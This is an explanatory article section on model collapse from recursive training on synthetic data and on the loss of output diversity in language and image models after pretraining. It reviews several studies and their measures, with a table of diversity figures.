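Model collapse has a similar name to mode collapse but happens over successive models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes how models gradually lose the original distribution, starting with rare cases, when each model's output enters the training data of the next. The output of later models may barely resemble the original data and often has much less variety.

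Random sampling alone can cause this loss of variety. Suppose a joke makes up one in 1,000 texts, and each model trains only on 1,000 samples from the one before. The joke has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from the first set of samples, and if it is, a model that copies its data perfectly can't bring it back. Eventually only one text remains, and each text's chance of being that one equals its original share. A rare text can therefore be the one left by chance, whereas training on rewards tends to favour the more likely of two equally good answers.

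Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned each later version on continuations written by the one before. Performance declined when they kept none of the original text, but only slightly when they kept 10 per cent of it. The later models wrote more of the text that the original model considered likely, but also some that it would never have written, so their output did not simply narrow. The team generated the continuations with beam search, which looks for highly probable text, so part of the drift towards likely text may come from the search method.

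Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, questioned the assumption that new data replace old data. They pretrained a series of small language models on simple stories. Performance on the original kind of text got worse when each model's output replaced the previous data, but stayed the same or improved when they added the output to the existing data. The larger training set doesn't fully explain this difference, because models still got worse, though more slowly, on an equally large set made entirely of the latest model's output.

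Their analysis of linear models helps explain the difference. If each model's output replaces the previous data, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total after 100 generations is 100 times what the first generation added. If the data are still entirely synthetic but the dataset grows with each generation, generation i adds 1/i as much error as the first, and the total after 100 generations is about 5.2 times the first generation's error. If the original data and all later output are kept, generation i adds 1/i² as much, and the total is about 1.6 times the first generation's error and never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times, however many generations follow.

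A limit on the error does not guarantee that variety survives. In the same study, image models trained on a growing collection of face pictures still produced both men and women but apparently lost details such as glasses. The models' error also continued to rise slowly.

Other work is less reassuring. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Dohmatob and colleagues proved that as little as 0.1 per cent of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This can happen even when the error is bounded, because error can level off without rising. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulating data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. Regularly adding new real data also helps. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), a model remained stable when 90 per cent of each generation's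 data was new and real.

Part of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some papers count any increase in error as collapse, while others require the error to grow without limit. Another definition is the loss or blurring of modes, sometimes called mode collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues consider a catastrophic decline unlikely because developers keep their real data and improve its quality, but they expect some rare cases to disappear.

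### Variety lost before reward training

A single round of training on real text can also lose variety. In September 2026, Wu and Farnia reported in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* that the outputs of OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo all had lower conditional entropy than the text used to train them, meaning less variety in what follows a given piece of text.

In the main test, they took fragments of three to five tokens from the training text and compared the next two to four tokens with the model's own continuation. Each fragment came with only one real continuation, so they couldn't compute its entropy separately. They instead built a matrix of similarities between examples, in which two examples are alike only if both their fragments and their continuations are alike. The entropy of the matrix's eigenvalues, as in effective rank, gives the total variety.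 They then subtracted the part due to the fragments:

H(continuation | fragment) = H(fragment and continuation) − H(fragment)

For the model with one joke per topic, the two terms on the right are equal and the result is zero, as it should be. But the model with the same ten jokes for every topic would score as well as its training data, so this measure can miss a loss of variety across prompts.

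The table gives the effective number of distinguishable continuations, based on 20,000 examples.

| Model | Training text | Ordinary sampling | Always choosing the likeliest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 338.6 | 297.3 | 218.9 |
| Pythia | 262.6 | 241.8 | 176.4 |
| GPT-Neo | 260.0 | 238.5 | 179.4 |

Always choosing the most likely token reduces variety by about a third, but ordinary sampling still leaves a gap of 8 to 12 per cent, so the sampling method can't be the whole cause. The main tests used models with about 1 billion parameters, and the gap remained in models with up to 7 billion. The gap was smaller with more context, at only 3.6 per cent under ordinary sampling when OLMo continued a 32-token fragment for 64 tokens. Some of the larger gap may therefore come from how models handle very short fragments.

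Pretraining has no reward that favours a narrow answer, and its loss is lowest when the model matches the distribution of its text. The gap resembles mode collapse in a GAN in that the model falls short of an optimum that would preserve variety. Chatbot text on the web is unlikely to be the cause either, although *Generative AI mode collapse* argues that even models without RLHF now imitate ChatGPT because so much training data contains its output. Pythia and GPT-Neo learned from text that predates ChatGPT, and Wu and Farnia compared each model with its own training data.

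Image generators show a similar gap. With 20,000 captions from MS-COCO, the effective number was 40.5 for real photographs and 30.3 for images by SDXL, a diffusion model. This comparison is looser because SDXL's training data came from a different collection. Wu and Farnia also found gaps in models that generate images from ImageNet categories. These included both BigGAN and diffusion models, so the loss is not limited to adversarial training.

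At least some of the missing variety is recoverable without retraining. Wu and Farnia generated ten continuations for each fragment and gave more weight to the less typical ones, which raised the effective number for OLMo from 366 to 377. (The scale differs from that of the main test.)

Studies that start from a base model can therefore show how much diversity post-training removed, but they leave out any earlier loss. Even the Olmo 3 line that kept most of its base model's diversity may have less variety than its training text. We can't add the earlier loss to the post-training loss, because the studies used different measures.

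### Which senses fit language models

In narrowed language models, "mode collapse" best describes a loss of variety among responses to the same prompt. This loss is usually partial, as in Lee and colleagues' GRPO runs and most collapsed GANs. Fewer models lose modes across all their outputs, as Zhao and colleagues' small models did when they came to write nearly every solution in one format.

"Collapse", meaning failure to reach a broad optimum, describes the gap left by pretraining. It also describes RLVR with a KL penalty when the probabilities of equally good answers drift apart. It doesn't describe RLHF when the reward model's scores make a narrow policy optimal. Better optimisation may help in the first two cases, but in that RLHF case the reward or the penalty has to change.

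"Model collapse" is a poor name for narrowing within one training run. Model collapse happens when developers train each new model on unscored output from an earlier one. RLVR trains a model on its own answers, but it scores those answers and updates the same model's weights. The two could still occur together if developers trained later models on a narrowed model's answers.
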